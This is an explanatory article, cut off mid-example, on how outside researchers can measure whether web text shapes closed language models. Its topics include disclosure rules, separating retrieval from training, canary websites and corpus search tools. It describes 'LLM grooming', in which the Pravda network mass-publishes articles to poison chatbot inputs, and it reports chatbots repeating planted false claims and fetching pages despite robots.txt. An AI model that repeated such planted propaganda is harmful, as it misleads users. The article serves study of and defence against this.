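# Measuring from outside how training data shapes the behaviour of language models

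## What outsiders cannot see and what "influence" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the program responds to any input. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through chat products and programming interfaces, but they rarely disclose the training texts, the training methods or the weights. A closed model is one that outsiders can query without being able to see any of these three things.

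Many people now get information from language models, and researchers outside the companies that build them would like to know whether a particular body of web text changes the answers. For example, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether government control of the press affects what models write about governments. Outside researchers have to study such effects indirectly. They also need a fairly exact definition of "changes the answers", because several weaker claims are easy to mistake for it.

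Suppose a website carries 5,000 articles praising Tarnbeck Pumps, a fictional maker of irrigation pumps, and a researcher suspects that the site makes chatbots describe Tarnbeck more favourably.

### From web page to answer

Before a model can learn from the Tarnbeck articles, somebody has to collect them. AI companies run crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away with a file called robots.txt. Companies also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated snapshots, and add licensed collections, text from users and contractors, and synthetic text written by other models. The owner can see a crawler's visit in the server's logs, but nobody outside the company can see whether the company kept the pages.

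Engineers discard much of the collected text. They filter the pages for language, quality and safety, and they deduplicate, which means deleting pages that exactly or nearly repeat others. If the 5,000 articles all follow one template, deduplication might leave a few dozen. These steps can have unintended effects. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that toxicity filters may disproportionately remove text in dialect and that deduplication may change how often a fact appears. The remaining text is the training corpus, which is all the text the company trains the model on. Companies readily acknowledge that they filter and deduplicate, but they don't disclose their rules and thresholds.

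In pretraining, the first and longest stage, software cuts the text into tokens, short chunks often only a few characters long. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*(actual next token | preceding tokens), averaged over trillions of positions. Training on one article changes the weights very slightly, and later text may reinforce or undo that change. Engineers choose how heavily to sample each kind of source, so a model may train on an encyclopedia several times and a trade blog once. Outsiders don't know these proportions or the order of the training text.

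Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected or higher-quality text. Public accounts do not always describe it separately. Anthropic, for instance, divides the training of its Claude models broadly into pre-training and post-training, so a reader cannot tell which documents were used again later in training.

In post-training, the company turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good performance. The company might teach the model to name several suppliers whenever a user asks for buying advice, which could reduce the influence of the Tarnbeck articles, whatever their effect in pretraining. The company mostly keeps the examples, the instructions to raters and the reward rules private.

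Users do not interact with even a finished model directly. The company usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's question. It may send different questions to different models. It may also use retrieval, which means fetching web pages when the user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. If a chatbot looks up the Tarnbeck site and repeats the praise it finds there, its answer is not evidence about training, which is why retrieval tests come early in any investigation.

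### What an outsider can get at

Access comes in degrees, and the available methods depend on the degree.

| Access | What the researcher receives | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | Answers to prompts | Comparing answers across subjects, languages and model versions; asking the model to continue a known passage |
| Token probabilities | The probability of some or all candidate tokens at each position | The stronger forms of membership inference (inferring whether a given text was in the corpus); measuring small shifts in an answer without sampling it hundreds of times |
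| Fine-tuning through an interface | A private copy that the company trains on the researcher's examples | Testing how readily added text moves the answers, from a starting point whose corpus remains secret |
| Open weights | The model itself, on the researcher's own machines | Full probabilities and internal states; control of the system prompt; continued pretraining, that is, further next-token training on added documents |
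| Fully open model | Weights, corpus, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Searching the actual corpus; retraining with the text and without it |

A developer can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its Inkling model, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, for anyone to download. The programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying data documentation.

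Access through commercial interfaces varies by model and changes without much notice. In 2025 OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per position on its ordinary chat models but withheld them on its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's interface returned only text. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning on several, but not all, of its models. A researcher in late 2026 has to check the documentation for the exact version under study, and would be prudent to design the main comparison to need only generated text.

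### What the disclosure rules reveal

Two laws now require companies to publish information about their training data. One is the European Union's AI Act, which has required a public summary for newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. Companies report the amount of text in one of three bands, the highest of which covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to give the mix of sources or identify individual works. The mandatory sections also leave out text that a model retrieves when answering a question, although the Commission concedes in a footnote that this text may significantly influence outputs.

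The template includes a list of the top 10 per cent of all crawled domains by amount of content taken. At 1,000 tokens an article, the Tarnbeck site comes to 5 million tokens, one part in two million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. But most websites are small, so the site might well rank in the top tenth, and then anyone could find it on the list.

The large companies have not supplied such lists. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the field for domain names contains only categories, including technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, likewise gives kinds of site and notes that addresses ending in .com, .org and .net are included. The Commission's wording gives the companies some justification, because the notice describes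 a summary "in a summarised narrative form", while the template attached to it calls for the list itself. Both companies acknowledge using Common Crawl, but neither identifies the snapshots, so a researcher cannot check their contents in the archive.

These two documents are fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had said which specific websites it crawled. By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries and 46 more models that apparently lacked one. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The top grades went mostly to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. Providers may yet give fuller answers,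 since the EU's AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

California's law has produced less. It specifies 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions "trillions of tokens" and names no dataset. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish stands in the meantime.

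The disclosures give investigators some useful crawler names and dates. Site owners can search their server logs for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and ClaudeBot, Anthropic's. OpenAI reports crawling until May 2026 and gathering some data as late as 6 August for a model it released on 3 September, so articles first published in October cannot have been in that release's corpus. The starting dates are less certain. OpenAI dates the start of its crawling to about March 2013 in the European document, but the start of its data collection to about 2018 in the Californian one. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a given domain and trained on protected works from it.

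### Influence as a counterfactual

Suppose now that the researcher puts 200 questions about farm equipment to a model, and that a judge model, a language model used to rate the answers of others, scores each answer from 1 to 7 for how favourable it is to Tarnbeck. Call the average *S*. For a text or body of text *T*, influence on this behaviour is

**Influence(*T*) = E[*S* | trained with *T*] − E[*S* | trained without *T*]**

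Here E is the expected value, the average over many training runs carried out the same way. We average because two models trained on identical data still differ somewhat due to random seeds and hardware, which is called run-to-run noise. Suppose models trained with the articles average 4.6 and models trained without them average 4.3, so the influence is 0.3. If single runs differ from their group's average by up to 0.2 in either direction, comparing just one model from each group could give any value from −0.1 to 0.7.

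The definition is standard in causal inference. Frauen and colleagues write *Y*(*a*) for the outcome that would follow if developers made choice *a*, and E[*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′)] for the effect of choosing *a* over *a*′. Here, *a* is a corpus with the Tarnbeck articles and *a*′ is one without them.

Defining influence this way means deciding what replaces the articles when they are removed, because replacing them with neutral pump reviews is a different comparison from replacing them with random web pages. It also means deciding what "without" covers. Other sites may have quoted the articles. An earlier model may also have learned from them and then written synthetic text for its successor, in which case deleting the originals would leave text derived from them in the training data. (OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra.) The result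 applies only to the questions asked, so an influence of 0.3 on questions about farm equipment can't be used to infer the influence on questions about company ethics.

For a closed model, outsiders never observe the average score without the text. The company trained the model it sells on one corpus, and if that corpus included the articles, the model without them does not exist. Making it would require the corpus, the code, the later training stages and the computing budget, and even the company would seldom think the answer worth the cost of a full retraining. More queries would not help, because even a million answers would only measure the existing model's score more precisely. In the terms used by Frauen and colleagues, this is a problem of identifiability (whether the available data determine the effect at all under stated assumptions) rather than estimation.

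The researcher therefore has to substitute something for the missing counterfactual, such as the same company's previous model or the same model's answers about a rival pump maker with no such website. Each substitute also differs from the true counterfactual in other ways. Tarnbeck may have bought a friendly website because it was already prospering, and newspapers may have praised the company independently. Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem inside the industry. If a system sends harder questions to a larger model, a simple comparison of the records can make the larger model look worse.

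The comparison becomes possible with a fully open model. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained one such small model, OLMo-2-1B, on 210 billion tokens, of which they had altered 1.8 per cent to run ten experiments at once. They compared the result with a baseline model that matched it except for the planted material. Each side of the formula was therefore measured on an actual trained model, though from only one training run. Retraining studies build on this design, but their results describe a different and much smaller model than the one the public uses.

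### Four claims that are easily confused

Someone who says the Tarnbeck site "got into" a chatbot may mean any of four things. Each needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

*The text was available to crawlers.* The site is public, its robots.txt file blocks no crawlers, and the logs record a visit from GPTBot. The company's quality filter may still have removed all 5,000 articles as advertising. Finding the site in a Common Crawl snapshot would not show that the company trained on the articles either, because it may have used another snapshot or filtered that one differently.

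*The text was in the corpus.* Even if 40 articles survived deduplication and the model trained on every one, it may have kept hardly anything from them. Bordt and Pawelczyk put the answers to test questions in their training data. Answers repeated four times gave the finished model an advantage of only about one percentage point, against 19 points for answers repeated 144 times. Further training had removed most of the effect of the answers repeated only four times.

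*The model retained the text.* The model can complete Tarnbeck's slogan when given half of it, and it can name the founder. But when a farmer asks which pump to buy, it may give the same advice as if the site had never existed. A model can retain a company's claim to be the best without recommending the company.

*The text changed answers on other questions.* The model now recommends Tarnbeck to the farmer more often than it would have if it had been trained without the articles. Only this claim is about influence in the formula's sense.

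The result of a test for one item on the list is only a partial guide to the others. Influence through training does require that the articles, or text derived from them, were in the corpus and left some trace in the weights. But a recall test may miss that trace, since a model might describe Tarnbeck more favourably while being unable to reproduce a single sentence. Successful recall also does not prove that a particular text was in the corpus. In another of their experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the model completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences word for word although those exact sequences had never appeared in its training data.

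Waight and colleagues found media scripted and curated by the Chinese state in training datasets, which is evidence about inclusion. When they gave an open-weight model additional pretraining on such media, it answered more positively about China's political institutions and leaders. This is evidence about influence, but in a model they had altered themselves. They also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and found the Chinese answers more favourable. This pattern would be expected if state media had influenced those models too, but comparing languages does not show how a model trained with the text would differ from one trained without it.

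## Telling what a chatbot looked up from what its model learned

Building a new model takes months, but a chatbot with web search can repeat a page that went online last week. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, asked ten chatbots about a false claim that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, which came from a video staged by a Russian influence operation. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one chatbot repeated the claim as fact and cited an article dated 20 February. NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March, so the article was at most two weeks old when the chatbot cited it, and the chatbot had almost certainly looked it up.

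This kind of effect can also disappear quickly. If Tarnbeck Pumps publishes ten new articles and a chatbot starts praising the company's pumps within days, the model itself has not changed, and the chatbot may well go back to its old answer once the articles drop out of the search results.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways chatbots get web pages. Some consult an index, a store of pages that a crawler saved earlier. The index may belong to the chatbot company or to a search engine. Others load the page while the user waits. In both cases the model writes one answer from the fetched text and what it learned in training, and the wording doesn't reliably show which of these a claim came from.

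### Asking with search on and off

The obvious test is to ask the same questions with web search on and then with it off. Each question needs a new conversation, with memory and chat history disabled, so that nothing carries over from earlier ones. For the questions asked without search, the API is usually more reliable than the consumer product, because the researcher can send requests with no tools attached.

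Suppose the answers about farm equipment average 5.1 for favourability to Tarnbeck with search on and 4.6 with search off. The difference of 0.5 is the effect of everything the chatbot looked up, including pages unrelated to the Tarnbeck site. A study of training would use the 4.6.

One problem with the comparison is that a chatbot with search switched on does not always search. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,929 answers that search-enabled models gave to users of LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. In 15.6 per cent of them, the model's search log listed no pages. An average taken with search on therefore mixes answers that drew on fetched pages with answers that probably did not.

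Switching search off in a consumer product may also leave some forms of retrieval on. A researcher can check by publishing a page with an invented fact, waiting until search engines have indexed it, and asking about it with search off. If the chatbot gives the invented fact, the product is still fetching pages. The model behind the programming interface may also be a different version from the one in the chat product, or lack its system prompt, so the 4.6 strictly describes only the model that the researcher queried.

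The wording of the question matters too, because a model can go along with a false claim it has never met if the question takes that claim for granted. For example, NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Trump's app Truth Social, which he had not done. A sensible control is to add false claims that the researcher has just made up and never published. The rate at which the model accepts those, with search off, is the baseline for the claims under study.

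### What citations leave out

Many audits count the links under an answer, which are easy to log but are an incomplete record of what the model read. Strauss and colleagues compared the pages in each search log with the pages the answer cited.

| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the search log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
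| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing link in Gemini's answers. The close match between the pages GPT-4o logged and the pages it cited is probably misleading too. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trims its logs to the pages it cites, and 7 per cent of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. All these models date from spring 2025 and the companies have since replaced them, so a researcher would have to repeat the measurements on the current ones.

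A link can also mislead because an answer may not follow the page it cites. In late 2025 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on three international conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its report *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) found that 57 per cent of the answers cited state-aligned outlets. In one case ChatGPT wrote that more than half of Gaza was under some form of Israeli control, while the two articles it linked put comparable figures at 70 and 81 per cent. FDD attributes the prevalence of state media partly to what AI companies train on, but its count of links cannot support that because a search tool chose the links.

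Counting cited domains misses text that reaches a chatbot through another site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites. A chatbot that reads such an article may repeat the network's claim but link only to Wikipedia. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 and then began citing Pravda posts on VK, a Russian social network.

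### Dates and server logs

A model cannot have learned a text that appeared after its training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its corpus, so very recent claims are useful for studying retrieval. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) tested Claude for NewsGuard in late April 2026 on false claims that had spread since January. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers collected answers in mid-July about false stories that had first appeared between December and July. The newest of these stories were almost certainly too recent for any training corpus.

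Text from before a model's training cutoff could have reached the answer through training or retrieval, so dates can rule out training but not retrieval. A company may also keep gathering some data after its main crawl ends, as OpenAI did, so researchers should use the latest cutoff date it gives. Even a new claim may resemble an older one. Claude told Marchl and colleagues that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft, a fabrication from 2026. It linked to a Russian state outlet's article from June 2024, which said that 45 men had died there.

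A website's owner can also check the server's logs. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) set up a web server and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on it. The log then showed a visitor identifying itself as ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's program for fetching pages at a user's request. A visit that coincides with the question is strong evidence that the chatbot looked the page up.

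The lack of such a visit is weak evidence against it, as Seiden and colleagues showed. They put up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks, such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them differently for every visitor. It identified visitors by the name their software gave and the network they came from. If a chatbot later wrote that a fictional Alice came from New York, the researchers could look up which crawler had received the New York version. They required at least two matching words to link a chatbot to a crawler. Each word came from a pool of at least a thousand, so they put the chance of two accidental matches at around one in a million.

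After two months they questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 returned words from the sites. By the researchers' count, ten of the 18 repeated versions that the server had given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude was one of these ten, and its answers contained what Brave's crawler had collected. The owner of such a site would find an old visit from a search engine in the log, but none from Anthropic. Six chatbots returned versions served to visitors that looked like ordinary web browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, returned versions served to eight different browser names and to Google's crawler.

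### Whether robots.txt keeps a site out of answers

Chatbots often work from stored copies, so a site's owner cannot easily withdraw a page. Seiden and colleagues took ten of their sites offline and used a robots.txt file to ask all crawlers to stay away from the other ten. They repeated their questions one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups of sites. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped doing so for both groups.

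The researchers added robots.txt after crawlers had already saved the pages, and the file is only a request not to come back. They did not test a site that had the file from its first day, and two weeks may be too short for a search engine to drop a page.

The experiment by Cui and colleagues is more direct evidence of disobedience. Their robots.txt file put one directory off limits. In a test on one server in March 2025, ChatGPT-User requested the file and then fetched a page from the forbidden directory anyway, although OpenAI's documentation at the time said that the program honoured such rules. In 2024 the researchers had also asked ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices and rankings on each of five websites that disallowed ChatGPT-User. Between 36 and 60 per cent of the answers were correct. Cui and colleagues treat the correct answers as violations too, but this is less convincing,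 because a chatbot might find the price of a camera or a film's rating in a search engine's index or on another site.

Adding a robots.txt file today does not create a clean "unexposed" site to compare with an exposed one when studying influence. Blocking only GPTBot, which gathers training text for OpenAI, does not either, because ChatGPT's answers in the canary experiment contained words served to a separate OpenAI crawler, OAI-SearchBot.

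### Invented claims on the live web

When someone invents a claim, we know when it first appeared, which removes much of the uncertainty about where a chatbot got it. The best-known case is bixonimania, a disease invented by the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two posts on the blogging site Medium introduced the disease on 15 March 2024, and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May. The lead author did not exist, and one paper thanked a professor at the fictional Starfleet Academy.

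Smithsonian Magazine reports that Copilot was describing the disease in April 2024. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's search engine also presented it as real. Copilot's answer came two to seven weeks after the first blog posts, so it very likely relied on retrieval. Osmanovic Thunström has said she was surprised by how seriously the chatbots took preprints, but if Copilot answered before 26 April, the preprints were not yet out and it could only have used the blog posts.

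ChatGPT's answers in 2026 are harder to interpret. It told the journal *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then said a few days later that the disease was real. Two years had passed, so the hoax could have entered a training corpus, perhaps along with articles exposing it. The change could equally have come from different search results, or just from randomness in how models choose words.

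A follow-up could separate these possibilities fairly easily. A researcher would ask two models about bixonimania with tools turned off, one with a training cutoff before 15 March 2024 and one with a later cutoff. The older model cannot have learned the word, so its answers would show how often a model treats any plausible-sounding disease as real. Only a clear difference in the newer model's answers would suggest an effect of training, and even that could have another cause, because the two models would differ in many other ways.

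The canary websites were a more controlled version of the same idea, since the invented details were random and the researchers knew exactly who had received which. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok repeated the details, but DeepSeek and three others did not. Seiden and colleagues consider retrieval the likely route, because they had told the chatbots to search the internet and the sites had been up for only two months. Their method identifies the crawler but does not show how the company then uses the page. Random text planted in advance can also test for training, but this requires a statistical comparison with unpublished text.

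### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of pro-Kremlin websites, about 150 of them in early 2025, that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. They put out an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them. One English-language site, for example, had 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard and others concluded that the articles were aimed mainly at AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

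NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as someone who already believed it, and as a propagandist trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it and 18.22 per cent did neither. The finding that chatbots repeated Russian propaganda a third of the time circulated widely.

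Researchers from Manchester and Bern replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times in each of two cities. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned familiar claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim.

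| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Answers | Repeated a false claim | Links to the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 | 15 claims, 3 phrasings | 450 | 34% | 56 answers (12%) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions, 8 runs each | 416 | 5% | 34 answers (8%) |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude only | 20 claims, 3 phrasings | 60 | 15% | Not counted separately |
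| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 claims, 2 phrasings | 180 | About 25% failed or gave a muddled answer | Not counted separately |

Much of the gap between 34 and 5 per cent probably comes from differences in method. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to obtain propaganda, and another third were worded as if the false claim were true, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked direct questions and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. It tested at least six products that Alyukov and colleagues did not, and did not publish results by chatbot, so nobody can compare the same products across the two studies.

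Timing may also have mattered, because NewsGuard had published some of its questions weeks before the second study, and companies can correct individual answers. In a test that November using two of the questions, described in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false. Microsoft's search summaries also disappeared for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company. Later audits therefore need new claims.

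Alyukov and colleagues also disagree with NewsGuard about the cause. They argue that links to Pravda result mostly from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They reason that if grooming had worked, the links should appear across all kinds of questions, but the three familiar questions produced none. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that all 34 links came from five narrow questions, 28 from Copilot and six from Grok.

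The pattern is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 416 answers suggests. On three of those five questions, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight runs, so the repetitions added little information. The comparison is effectively between three familiar questions and ten narrow ones.

A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either. Someone who wants to reach chatbots through search would do best where there is little competition, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt it here, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and they would expect a campaign aimed at voids to concentrate on obscure topics. But publishing in bulk would fill the voids too. The ISD's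 results fit the data-void account only loosely. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, reports that the ISD's questions about NATO and peace talks drew pro-Kremlin links far more often than its questions about refugees. Neither NATO nor the peace talks lack news coverage.

NPR's comparison of chatbots with ordinary search engines gives the strongest support for a search-based explanation. The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines, and left false stories unchallenged less often. In FDD's audit, Claude cited Pravda for a question on which Google's first 100 results contained no Pravda page. This isn't good evidence against a search-based explanation because, as FDD notes, Claude uses Brave's search engine, not Google's.

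Most of the false answers, however, did not link to Pravda. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers, true or false, linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. In the reply by Alyukov and colleagues, 17 of the 21 false answers had none. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. The false answers without links may have come from pages that the chatbot read but did not cite, from training, or from a tendency to say yes. The researchers consider hallucination, in which a model invents facts, an unlikely cause because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions.

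Changes over time also do not show whether false answers came from retrieval or training. The rate of false answers measured by NewsGuard doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained web access and declined fewer questions (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes both changes). Retrieval may well have caused part of the rise, but a chatbot that answers more questions also has more chances to be wrong. In 2026 Marchl and colleagues reported that Claude had become more vulnerable, based on three false answers to 20 ordinary questions about pro-Kremlin claims. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent.

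Neither NewsGuard nor its critics compared answers with search on and off, so their audits did not test whether Pravda articles influence models through training. To test this, researchers would need to ask a model about claims older than its training cutoff, using the API without tools. They would also need some evidence that the articles reached training corpora, for instance through Common Crawl.

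## Finding the text in open corpora

Outsiders cannot search the training data behind ChatGPT or Claude, but they can search Common Crawl and the training datasets that researchers have built from it. OpenAI and Anthropic also use Common Crawl, so text that appears often in these public datasets is probably in the companies' private ones too. This inference is weaker the more the private datasets differ from the public ones.

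### Public corpora as stand-ins

Each month Common Crawl's bot fetches pages from a list of addresses drawn more or less at random from a much larger database. Developers seldom train on the raw pages. CulturaX, a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, contains cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl text. DCLM-Baseline is much more selective and, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), keeps only the 10 per cent of a filtered and deduplicated crawl that a quality classifier rated highest. The fully open OLMo 2 models trained on DCLM-Baseline together with academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia. Searching that mixture shows what OLMo 2 was exposed to, but gives only an estimate for a closed model.

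Filtering is one reason the estimate can be wrong. The Tarnbeck site might have 5,000 articles in Common Crawl, 600 in CulturaX and none in DCLM-Baseline, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which corpus was filtered most like OpenAI's training data. Searching several corpora helps because text that passes both a lenient filter and a strict one is more likely to have passed a company's filter.

Licensed data can bias the estimate towards sites that don't block crawlers. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined about 4,000 of the largest web domains in three open corpora. By April 2024, nearly 45 per cent of the text from news sites came from domains whose robots.txt files shut out at least one AI organisation's crawler entirely, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. A newspaper can block Common Crawl and still sell its archive to an AI company. Its articles would then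 be in the company's corpus but missing from new public ones. Promotional sites and state media usually want readers and have little reason to block crawlers, so public corpora may overstate their share.

Synthetic text is harder to account for. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens that includes synthetic mathematics problems, and anyone can inspect the mix. Developers of closed models keep their synthetic training text secret. A search for Tarnbeck's original sentences would also miss any claims that an earlier model had reworded.

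### Search tools

Reading a trillion words for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All the places where "Tarnbeck pumps" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens, and their positions in the list give the count. The user enters a word or phrase of any length and gets the count and the documents that contain it. A count takes about 20 milliseconds.

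The index takes up several times as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced it to 44 per cent of the size of the text, but this made searches slower. They put DCLM-Baseline, an older corpus called the Pile and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025 behind a public web page, where anyone can paste in a distinctive Tarnbeck sentence and see how often it appears.

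*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes WIMBD, a platform that also produces statistics for a whole corpus, such as the number of documents from each domain, the languages, the dates mentioned and the amount of duplication. A researcher could use WIMBD to count the Tarnbeck articles in a corpus and check whether they are mostly copies of one another.

OLMoTrace works in the opposite direction. The user enters an answer from an OLMo model, and the tool returns passages of the answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data, with the documents they occur in. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

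1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the 4.6 trillion training tokens and that is not part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches made of the least common words, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

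The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little verbatim overlap. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 per cent in the decision. Someone investigating favourable answers about Tarnbeck might likewise trace the stock phrases around a recommendation without learning where the recommendation came from.

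Exact matching also misses reworded text. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables broke long matches into short fragments shared by many files, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. In ordinary prose, a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football club "the team", as Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt*. They labelled every mention, including pronouns, of every person, place and thing in English Wikipedia, and the resulting index outperformed string searches for 66 to 80 per cent of the subjects they tried.

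Labelling a whole web crawl this way would be expensive. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper option, a search engine that takes a phrase and returns similar phrases with words changed, added or dropped. It scores "bronze medals" at about 0.62 for similarity to "gold medal". The engine searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, but it compares phrases, so it will not find an argument retold in entirely different words.

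### Matching Chinese state media

A phrase search suits a researcher who knows which sentence to look for. But in the first of their six studies, Waight and colleagues wanted to know how much of a training corpus overlapped with any of more than 600,000 articles.

They compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with all 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX. The first collection contained 423,134 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The second contained 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology.

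For each pair of documents they listed every sequence of five consecutive words and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

**similarity(*A*, *B*) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)**

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the numbers of times sequence *i* occurs in documents *A* and *B*. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. If no sequence repeats within either document, the formula reduces to the number of shared sequences divided by the square root of the product of the two documents' sequence counts.

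Take these two sentences:

- *A*: "Tarnbeck pumps cut water use by a third on small farms"
- *B*: "Growers say Tarnbeck pumps cut water use by a quarter"

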